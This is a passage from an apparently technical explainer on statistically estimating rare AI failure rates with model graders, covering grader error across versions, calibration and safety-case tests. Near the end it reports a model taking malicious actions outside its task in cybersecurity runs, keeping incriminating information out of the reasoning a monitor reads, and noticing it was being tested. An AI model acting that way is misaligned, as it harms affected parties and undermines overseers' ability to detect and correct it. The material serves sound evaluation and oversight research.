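Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values usually make the failure more common.

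The tester samples outputs at several values of α without labelling them and measures how far the probabilities have moved from the base model's. These measurements indicate roughly where the failure rate will level off, and the tester picks a value of α before that point.

**Estimate.** The tester labels about 1,000 outputs at the chosen α and counts the failures. The token probabilities of those failures also reveal how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. If this slope stays constant, then:

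failure rate at β = failure rate at α × e^(slope × (β − α))

In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret strings without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12.1%. If the slope were 1.6, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 1.8 in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would make the estimate 2.4 times as high, so small errors in the slope matter when extrapolating this far.

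Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the count for 37 of them. The worst underestimate was 0.12 times the count, for a failure that occurred in about 0.008% of outputs. The worst overestimate was five times the count, for a failure that occurred in 0.39% of outputs.

The paper also used importance sampling on the same labelled outputs, weighting each failure by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the amplified model was. This was slightly more accurate for short expressions, where failures take a single form, but its estimates for longer functions were sometimes far off. One was 11 times too high because a single rare failure dominated it. Another was 0.013 times the count because the amplified model wrote none of the original model's failing programs.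 Its 95% interval, 0.008 to 0.02 times the count, was also far too low because it could not account for kinds of failure missing from the sample.

ALE's accuracy on other kinds of failure is uncertain, because all the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and software decided which outputs failed. If a model judged the outputs instead, ALE would estimate how often the judge flags an output, including any false alarms.

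### Three aims and three samples

A good sample for estimating the failure rate is different from a good sample for finding failures. The table compares ways of allocating 1,000 reviews in the running example, using the invented judge's scores.

| Outputs reviewed | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---:|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1 | 0.10 points |
| Neyman allocation, flagged and unflagged | 13 | 0.045 points |
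| Neyman allocation, six score bands | 36 | 0.030 points |
| The 1,000 with the highest scores | 83 | None, because the rest had no chance of review |

The method in the last row is best for a developer who wants examples to fix. But because the judge chose the 83 failures, they are weak evidence of how many other failures exist or what those look like.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show the same difference for teams deciding which prompts to test more. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five replies per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that produced an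 unsafe reply in the larger run.

The researchers then ranked the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first five replies, using a model trained on the other prompts' results. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed. A simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, captured 24%. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because an automated judge labelled the replies and a single flag in 150 counted as a failure for the prompt.

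Measuring the grader's accuracy requires a third sample. When the grader has labelled every output and failures are known to be rare, its specificity is easy to bound. In the running example it flagged 2,088 outputs, so it raised at most 2,088 false alarms, and its specificity is at least about 97.9%. Sensitivity is much harder to bound because it depends on how many failures are among the unflagged outputs. Reviewers found 90 failures among the flagged outputs. If they also review 500 unflagged outputs and find no failures, they can conclude only that sensitivity is at least 13%. Reviewing 2,900 unflagged outputs without finding a failure raises that lower bound only to 47%.

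By planting 100 known failures, a team could estimate a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of three points, but only for the kinds of failure it planted. A team that needs all three answers will usually do best with separate samples and a record of how it selected each output. If it adds failures from a targeted search to a random sample without weighting them, the estimated failure rate will be too high.

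### Escalation and unanimous errors

Many teams send an output to a person only when the judge's score is close to the threshold or when several judges disagree. This focuses human effort on cases that look difficult, but nobody checks outputs on which the judges are confidently and unanimously wrong.

Suppose a team applies the rule to Graders A and B from the earlier example, which have the same error rates and make mostly the same mistakes.

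| Verdicts | Outputs | Failures | Action |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both flag | 1,785 | 85 | Accept as failures |
| They disagree | 606 | 10 | Human review |
| Both pass | 97,609 | 5 | Accept as not failures |

After 606 reviews, the team would report 1,795 failures, a rate of 1.8%, when the true rate is 0.1%. The reviews would correct every disagreement but leave 1,700 shared false alarms and five shared misses. Neyman allocation for estimating the failure rate would send only about 7% of the reviews to the disagreements, 33% to the unanimous flags and 60% to the unanimous passes.

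More elaborate risk scores can catch some unanimous errors. The score in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* combines the panel's uncertainty with how far each judge departs from what the other judges' answers predict. Where available, it also includes whether the verdict changes when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the rubric. In one case, every judge chose the wrong answer, but the item received a risk score of 0.967 out of 1 because their verdicts were so sensitive to these changes.

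Accepting only the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 6.2% on MMLU and from 34.3% to 19.5% on Chatbot Arena votes. According to the paper, a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share systematic errors.

A team can keep the escalation rule and also have people review a random sample of the verdicts it would otherwise accept, with a known chance of selection for each. This is a form of two-phase sampling. Escalated outputs have a weight of 1, and the sampled ones have a larger weight. In the example, reviewing 100 of the 1,785 unanimous flags would find about five real failures, enough to show that most of the 1.8% were false alarms. Detecting the five shared misses would take far more reviews, because a random sample of 1,000 unanimous passes would have only a 5% chance of including even one.

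## Grader error that changes with the model version or its safeguards

Suppose a developer updates a model and its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Unlike the old version, the new one describes the danger when it refuses a request, and the grader misclassifies more of these refusals as harmful replies. The grader's sensitivity stays at 90%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%.

| | Old version | New version |
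|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Failures flagged | 900 | 450 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 2,985 |
| Flagged rate | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The flagged rate has gone up even though the model fails half as often. Grading more outputs would only make the false conclusion that the model got worse look more certain.

Differential error is grader error whose rate depends on which model or configuration produced the output. Error rates that are equal across two versions usually only shrink the measured gap between them, but differential error can also exaggerate or reverse it.

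### Splitting the comparison error

The change in the flagged rate has two parts:

p_new − p_old = J_old × (θ_new − θ_old) + D

D = θ_new × (Se_new − Se_old) + (1 − θ_new) × (Sp_old − Sp_new)

The first part is the true change multiplied by the grader's J on the old version, which shrinks it (attenuation). D is the differential part, and it is zero if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example, the first part is 0.88 × (−0.5) = −0.44 percentage points and D is 0.995 × 1 = +0.995 points, so the flagged rate rises by about 0.56 points. The true change was −0.5 points, so the comparison error is 1.06 points, of which attenuation accounts for only 0.06.

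The measured change has the wrong sign when D is opposite in sign to the true change and exceeds 0.44 points in size. A false-alarm rate of 2.45% on the new version would have been enough to cause this.

Changes in sensitivity matter much less when failures are rare. If sensitivity had fallen by ten points, D would have been only −0.05 points. On a test built from hard prompts, where half the outputs might be failures, the same fall would lower the flagged rate by five points.

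### A fixed judge and 35 coding agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured differential error on real updates. The outputs were patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, taken from 35 public submissions built on the same simple agent software. Before collecting the main verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive configurations, mostly model upgrades such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The judges saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but not the test results or the agent's name. A patch counted as a failure if it failed the benchmark's tests.

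Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through, which left three for the main analysis.

| Judge | Median sensitivity | Range across agents | Median specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 5–92.5% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 10–90.5% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 31–98% | 78% |

Part of that range could arise because agents fail on different issues, some of which are harder to judge. To separate this from differential error, Li compared verdicts on patches for the same issue with the same test result. All three judges' verdicts still differed by agent. Differential error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs for each of three judges), compared with about 1% of comparisons in simulations where judges' errors depended only on the issue and the test result.

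The errors mostly favoured better agents. On the same issues, the judges missed failures by the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, although the 250 issues were the same. Fifteen existing graders of web agents showed a similar tendency, but that data set included only four agents.

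When a better agent's mistakes are harder to spot, the judge overstates the improvement. This is the opposite of the opening example and probably more dangerous for safety, because the new version looks safer than it is. Averaged over the 60 comparisons, the differential part of the error added 6.8 points to the new version's apparent gain. Attenuation reduced it by about four, so the judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points.

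The effect on release decisions was moderate. Conclusions based on the judges' 95% intervals disagreed with the tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge found a significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in the other three, the judge missed an improvement. No judge gave a significantly higher score to a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse. But one change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's configuration lowered the share of issues solved by 0.4 points, and two judges scored it as a significant gain, of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

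It is unclear why better agents' failures are more convincing. One possible explanation is that judges find the agent's closing message persuasive and so accept a bad patch. Li tested this by showing judges the message, which changed the share of failures they missed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points. None of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

The paper has a single author, and its research repository is private, so outsiders cannot yet check that the plan came before the results. The tests are also an imperfect reference. Another model, GPT-5.5, disagreed with them on 23% of sampled failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of sampled passing patches that most had rejected. Its disagreements over accepted failures were no more common for stronger agents, which is some evidence that faulty tests don't explain the main pattern. Human review of the patches had not begun.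 The exact error rates may not apply to free text, or to judges that can run the code.

### Correcting with an old calibration set

The Rogan–Gladen correction does not fix the comparison if its error rates come from the old version. In the opening example, it gives (3.435% − 2%) / 0.88, or 1.63%, for a model that fails 0.5% of the time. The correction removes the attenuation but divides the differential part by J, so the estimated failure rate rises by 0.63 points, more than the uncorrected rate did.

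With the coding agents, the average size of the comparison error was 3.8 points without correction and 19.5 points after correction with the old version's error rates. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied the differential part of the error by roughly three to five. Some of the increase was noise, since simulated judges with no differential error also got about 1.5 to 1.7 times worse on average, compared with the observed factor of 5.2. In the incomplete data from Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

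*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that switching to another estimator does not avoid the problem. When PPI++ uses labels from one model to correct the estimate for another, and the grader's error rates are the same on both, only the weight λ = 1/J removes the bias. That weight makes PPI++ identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so any difference in the error rates is also multiplied by 1/J.

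The paper's clearest case comes from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

| Method | Labels used | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
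| Rogan–Gladen | One shared set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | A set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | A set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled an error that already had the wrong sign. With a judge this weak, even PPI++ with separate labels overestimated the lead.

Comparing J across models before sharing a calibration set is sensible but not sufficient. On the maths questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by 8.9 points, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

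### How safeguards change what the grader reads

A safeguard can change a grader's error rates even if the model stays the same. The simplest case is a filter that blocks some outputs before the user sees them. Suppose the filter is Grader A from the earlier example, and the team uses Grader B, which makes mostly the same mistakes, to measure what gets through.

| Outputs that Grader B reads | Failures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
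|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| The 97,912 that the filter lets through | 10 | 50% | 99.7% |

The filter removes most of the failures that Grader B would have caught and most of the outputs it would have flagged wrongly. If the team used the old error rates to correct the new flagged rate of 0.31%, it would get a failure rate of −1.9%.

Evaluators also have to decide how to grade the blocked outputs. If users see a standard notice in place of these outputs and the grader marks that notice as a failure, the grader will raise 2,088 false alarms, more than 20 times the number of real failures before filtering. This error is easy to check for because the notice is always the same.

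Many safety tests leave such filters out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can stop two of the company's models while they are writing an unsafe answer, and another layer that scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs. The card's tests for disallowed content run without these safeguards. This is a reasonable way to measure the model, but calibrating a grader on those outputs doesn't show how accurate it would be on the text that users receive.

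An answer that a safeguard stops halfway is hard to grade. If a reply breaks off after three of ten dangerous steps, one reviewer may fail it because the model complied, and another may pass it because the instructions are useless. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) has some evidence on unfinished work, from a customer-service agent degraded with settings such as limits on its output length and number of steps. The agent's success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but its customer satisfaction scores hardly moved. The average score from a judge that could see the agent's tool calls fell more sharply, from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. One transcript that stopped mid-task, and so failed completely, got the highest human rating of any degraded version.

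A new model version or safeguard may also replace outright refusals with partial answers, which give general information but withhold the dangerous details. More replies then fall near the boundary of the policy, where reviewers and model judges are more likely to disagree. The wording around the content can also affect judgments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A safeguard that made the model apologise before giving the same harmful answer could therefore lower the flagged rate.

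Some defences may also garble the model's text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that judges can do worse on distorted text, and on models and defences they weren't validated on. A grader might flag an incoherent reply as harmful because it contains alarming words, or pass a harmful one because it looks like nonsense.

These results are only indirect evidence about safeguards. Bodhwani and colleagues used length and step limits rather than a safety filter, and the experiments in *A Coin Flip for Safety* varied the attacks and the models but not the defences. Neither study measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on the same system with and without a safeguard, so a team that adds one should make that measurement itself.

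It also helps to keep blocked attempts separate from the text under test. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) wrapped an agent in a checking layer that could approve or reject changes to a database. The layer stored rejected drafts in its own log, so the conversation the benchmark scored had the same structure as one without checks. With the checks turned off, the agent averaged 0.36 on 50 airline tasks with or without the layer, which suggests that the layer itself didn't affect performance. Evaluators can use the log to estimate how often the agent attempts something forbidden, and the scored conversation to estimate how often the whole system fails.

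### Changes in the outputs, the judge and the policy

A common way to monitor a judge is to have it periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, often called anchors. Since the outputs and labels never change, any change in the scores must come from the judge.

| What changed | What happens on the anchors | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs, through a new model or safeguard | Nothing | Labels on current outputs |
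| The judge model or its settings | Agreement with the labels may change | A new estimate of the judge's error rates |
| The written policy | The old labels no longer define a failure | New labels under the new policy |

In the opening example, the anchors would contain only the old style of refusal. The judge would wrongly flag 2% of them both before and after the update, so the team would not notice the problem. As Li points out, anchors can show that a judge is stable but not that it is accurate on the outputs under test.

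Anchors are useful when a provider updates or retires the judge model. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which studies judges used to train safer models, notes that either change can alter a safety gate. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) warns that a new judge's scores are not comparable with human scores or earlier judges' scores. It corrects for this by running the new judge on conversations that people have scored, then rescaling the judge's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. This puts the scores on a common scale, but two judges with the same mean and standard deviation can still disagree about which conversations are bad.

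Some verdicts will change even if the team doesn't change the judge. When Li sent 100 old patches to the same three judges again a few days later, between 86% and 91% of their verdicts stayed the same. A team should therefore run the old judge on the anchors more than once to learn how much variation is normal before attributing changed verdicts to an update.

A new policy makes the anchors misleading because their labels follow the old one. A judge updated with the new rules may agree less with those labels because it is applying the rules correctly. If the team forgets to update the judge, agreement will stay high even though the judge is still grading by the old policy.

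A mismatch between the policy a judge applies and the reference can also look like differential error. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge τ-bench conversations in which agents handled retail customers. GPT-4o succeeded 9 percentage points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the benchmark's database check, but 17.8 points more often by GPT-6 Sol's judgments (interval 11.8 to 24.1). The written policy forbids agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the database check doesn't test for this. In conversations that passed the database check, Claude broke the rule about seven times per conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two conversations. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of the Claude conversations that had passed and cited the rule in nearly a third of them.

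Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on whether breaking that rule should count as a failure. More labels from the database check would not settle this, so the team has to choose the standard before measuring the judge against it.

### Comparing scores across system cards

Scores from different system cards may reflect different graders and policies as well as different models. OpenAI warns in its July 2026 card that "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time", so scores from outside the card's own table are generally not comparable. It repeats the warning in its August 2026 card. Both cards include new results for some earlier models, which is much better than copying the old numbers, but OpenAI tests the latest versions of those models rather than the ones it first released.

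In the July card, OpenAI also merged "hate" and "harassment" into one test because they overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. Someone following only the names would see a break in the series where a test was just renamed, and could easily miss a real one.

Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

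Using the same inputs and the same grader for both models removes several of these problems, but the grader's error rate can still differ between the models. For the July card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final reply, and labelled the replies automatically. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called statistically significant. But a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the grader's false-alarm rate would produce the same result with no real change. OpenAI checked the simulation by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated replies with its real ones, but a check on one model cannot show whether the grader's error rate differs between the two. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

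### Fresh labels and paired audits

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a sample of current outputs from both versions. In a paired audit, the team draws prompts at random, has people label both versions' outputs for each prompt, and averages the differences. The estimate comes from the human labels, so differences in the model judge's error between versions cannot bias it. PPI++ can also use the judge's verdicts on the remaining prompts, but only to make the estimate more precise.

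The gain in precision from PPI++ may be small. In simulated audits of 80 SWE-bench issues, the average 95% interval was 14.9 percentage points wide with test results alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++, which is 5% narrower. Both kinds of interval contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based only on the judge. The gain was small partly because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same issues. Only the issues where their results differ show which version is better, and the judges were less accurate on those.

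Even the narrower interval is too wide for most updates, because half of the true differences in the study were smaller than five points. Li calculates that if two versions differ on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five points, an audit needs about 780 labelled pairs to detect the difference 80% of the time on future tasks. With a fairly good judge, it needs about 610.

Rare failures require more prompts. For the fall from 1% to 0.5%, the same calculation gives 1,600 to 4,700 prompts without a judge, with two labels per prompt. The number depends on how often the two versions fail on the same prompts.

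If the main worry is false alarms, reviewing only flagged outputs takes much less time. In the opening example, people reading 300 random flags from each version would find about 94 real failures for the old version and 39 for the new one. Scaled up to all flagged outputs, that is about 900 and 450 real failures, and the difference has a standard error of about 100. At 57 seconds each, the 600 reviews take less than ten hours and show that the rise in flags came from false alarms.

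The team must still sample unflagged outputs to check for missed failures. If the new version still had 1,000 failures but the grader's sensitivity had fallen to 45%, reviewers would also find about 450 flagged failures.

### Testing whether error rates carry over

A team can reuse an old calibration set more safely if it first tests the calibration on a small labelled sample from the new model. Landesberg and Narayan test whether the calibrated scores are right on average. Their calibration passed for a near-copy of the original model, a more expensive model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose true scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. When the calibration fails, they either recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score.

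With few labels, this test can catch a large shift but may easily miss a small one. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% with 80% power would take about 3,800 randomly chosen non-failures from each version. An average can also look right when extra false alarms and extra missed failures cancel out.

ANCHOR, a method from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, needs no human labels for the new model. It uses past comparisons by people and by model judges to learn how strongly each judge responds to differences that people care about, and how features such as length or formatting sway it. In simplified form:

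log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = c × (human score of A − human score of B) + bias(A) − bias(B)

ANCHOR estimates c and the bias function from older models, then solves for the new model's human score. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena by treating each of 20 models in turn as the new one. On average, it placed the new model 0.55 positions from its rank in the human votes, compared with 0.85 for the next best method.

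ANCHOR assumes, without testing it, that a judge's behaviour carries over to a new model once the analyst has accounted for the measured features. Its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, though that score was itself an estimate. A new refusal style that the features don't capture would bias the result. ANCHOR also ranks models by preference, so it cannot supply a failure rate.

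Bodhwani and colleagues built GAUGE to find out where a judge can be trusted. They ran 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, and compared a judge's ranking with one based mainly on database checks. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time (95% interval: 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% for agents further apart. New versions are often close to the ones they replace, so the 31% is the more relevant figure for an update.

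Adjusting the judge's scores for different kinds of simulated customer raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the adjustment, but the correlation was only 0.68 on kinds of customer left out of the fitting. Averaging four judges left the error rate at 31%, because they tended to get the same pairs of agents wrong. Declining to rank two agents when the gap between their scores was within the noise cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

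Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the audit when there is a new judge, a new simulated user, a shift in the pool of agents, or candidates that are nearly equal, rather than on a fixed schedule. For safety tests, a new safeguard, refusal style or written policy should also prompt a repeat audit.

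## From graded outputs to a claim in a safety case

Suppose a developer has audited its grader on current outputs and wants to claim in a safety case that its model fails on fewer than 0.5% of a certain kind of request. The claim is true in the running example, where the failure rate is 0.1%, but 100,000 graded outputs and a calibration set of 600 are not enough to support it.

### The steps from a sample to a claim

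| Step | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Definition of a failure | A written policy, and labels showing how consistently reviewers apply it |
| Input distribution | Where the inputs came from, how the team sampled them, and which system prompt and safeguards were on |
| Grader | The exact model, prompt and threshold, fixed before the test |
| Grader's error rates | Counts from reference labels on outputs like those in the test |
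| Estimate | The number of flags and the correction method |
| Interval | Allowance for error in the grader's measured error rates as well as in the sample |
| Decision rule | The limit and the accepted risk of a wrong pass, chosen before the results |

Problems with a metric's definition are easy to miss once a score exists. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of summarising a colonoscopy report. A completeness score that weights every fact equally would barely fall if the summary left out the number of polyps, though that omission could make the summary useless. "Faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports every statement or only that it contradicts none.

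A small change in the inputs can move the failure rate from one side of a limit to the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the UK AI Security Institute looked for malicious actions outside the task, such as attacks on open-source projects. Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A claim of "below 0.5%" would be wrong for the first set of instructions and unproven for the second, because 2 failures in 500 are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.3%.

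Decision rules can change after the results come in. Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds below which it could easily rule out a high level of skill at automating AI research, and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company still ruled out this level of skill, mainly because of qualitative impressions and a staff survey in which none of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on expert opinion rather than on the original thresholds.

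### Turning a limit on failures into a limit on flags

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats the claim as a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at least α, the limit in the claim. It accepts the claim only if the grader raises too few flags for that assumption to be plausible.

A model that fails at exactly the limit would have an expected flagged rate of:

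α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

TPR, the true positive rate, is the grader's sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus its specificity. In the running example, a limit of 0.5% on the failure rate becomes a limit of 2% + 88% × 0.5% = 2.44% on the flagged rate. The expected flagged rate is 2.09%, which is 0.35 percentage points below that limit.

The team has only estimates of the grader's error rates, so Feng and colleagues lower the limit to allow for chance. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, the flagged rate must be below:

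c = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]

Here n is the number of graded outputs, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled non-failures. The three terms account for sampling error in the flag rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. With 500 labelled non-failures, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extends about 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate, more than three times the margin. The limit on the flag rate falls to 1.41%, and the model doesn't pass. A model that never failed would usually not pass either, since the grader would still flag about 2% of its outputs.

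Every row of the next table except the last is based on 100,000 graded outputs and 100 labelled failures. The limits are what the team would get if its error-rate estimates were exactly right.

| Labelled non-failures | Flagged rate must be below | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1.41% | under 10% |
| 5,000 | 2.11% | about 50% |
| 11,000 | 2.21% | about 80% |
| Error rates known exactly | 2.36% | nearly 100% |

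Labelling 11,000 non-failures would take about 174 hours at 57 seconds each. The team could instead have people label about 1,260 random outputs and accept the claim if they found at most two failures. This also keeps the risk of a wrong pass at 5%, takes 20 hours, and passes the model 87% of the time.

Failing the test is not evidence that the model exceeds the limit. In this example, the model is five times better than the claim requires, but the calibration set is too small to show it.

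### A cheaper route through a stricter threshold

To show that failures are rare, a team can instead use the upper limit from partial identification, which is the flagged rate divided by the grader's sensitivity. The team can calculate this limit without estimating the false-alarm rate. The limit is too high to be useful with the running example's grader, but it works well if the grader raises few false alarms.

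At its strictest setting, the invented judge from the table of thresholds flags 0.16% of outputs and catches 60% of failures. Allowing for chance, its true flagged rate is probably below 0.18%. The failure rate is then below 0.5% as long as the judge catches at least 36% of failures. If it caught 60 of 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would start at about 50%, well above the required 36%.

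The team would need no labelled non-failures at all. The difficulty is in finding 100 failures that resemble the ones the model really produces.

### How firm the 5% is

Feng and colleagues describe their test as having a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem bounds the risk of a wrong pass by 5% plus a remainder of unspecified size that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. They warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits as a future improvement.

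The approximation is cautious in the running example, where a model that failed exactly 0.5% of the time would pass in about 2.5% of cases, half the intended risk. But it can also make a wrong pass more likely than intended. Suppose a grader raises no false alarms but catches only half of failures, and the calibration set is a random 400 outputs from a model at the 0.5% limit. The set would contain about two failures. If it contains exactly two, there is a 25% chance that the grader catches both, and then the formula uses a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty. With 100,000 graded outputs, the team would then pass this model, or even one that failed 0.9% of the time. With two failures in the set, the risk of a wrong pass is therefore 25% instead of the intended 5%.

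Reusing a calibration set creates another problem, because the 5% holds only as an average over many possible calibration sets. If the grader happened to flag 18 of the 500 labelled non-failures instead of the expected 10, the limit on flags would be about 2.66%. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would then pass almost every time the team reused that set. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing the judge on the same labels that calibrate it, which raises the risk of a wrong pass.

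### When a judge beats a hand count

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely than a hand count to pass a model that deserves it. It assumes large samples, and that the calibration set is a random sample that the hand count could use instead. With θ as the true failure rate:

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/θ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

In the running example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 21.7, so the judge is far from good enough. Even perfect specificity would not make it good enough, because a random calibration set contains too few failures to measure its sensitivity well. But if the limit were 25% and the model failed 15% of the time, the right side would be 0.40 and the same judge would help.

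The paper's simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. Feng and colleagues also tested small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and replies to safety prompts from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Llama models served as judges. All the methods kept the risk of a wrong pass to about 5%. The new test did better than the hand count when the judge was good, but could do worse when the judge was poor.

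Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the new test. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power to get explicit error rates, which help a team choose a judge. A version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates beat every practical method, so it would be valuable to know those rates more precisely. These experiments support the method where failures are common, but provide little evidence about limits such as 0.5%.

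### What developers publish about their graders

Developers' reports usually contain some of the evidence in the first table, but the amount varies from test to test. OpenAI gives Astra's refusal rates, with 95% intervals, for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It tested the monitors for misuse in biology and cybersecurity on difficult examples that subject-matter experts and staff had checked.

OpenAI gave less support for its forecast of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast relied on automatic labels but included figures as precise as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. OpenAI tested for changes from the previous model at the 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories. In tests of ten independent categories with no real changes, at least one would appear significant about 65% of the time.

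The Astra card describes a more detailed simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn for every task, and a monitor read the model's reasoning and rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%), which OpenAI reports as a 53% reduction. If the two sets of flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

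That interval ignores errors by the monitor. To support a claim that Astra takes such actions in fewer than one in 1,000 of these tasks, the monitor would have to catch at least 84% of them. This follows from dividing the upper limit on the flagged rate by the monitor's sensitivity, as before. OpenAI reports tests of monitors' sensitivity on separate evaluations, but a monitor may perform differently on ordinary coding work.

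Comparing the two models requires a weaker assumption. If there were no false alarms and both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's sensitivity to Astra's misbehavior would have to be less than half its sensitivity to GPT-5.6 Sol's to explain the result. That would be a large drop, but OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor reads. Astra also more often showed awareness of being tested, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness gave a similar reduction, of about 57%.

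Anthropic has published error rates for one of its graders. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

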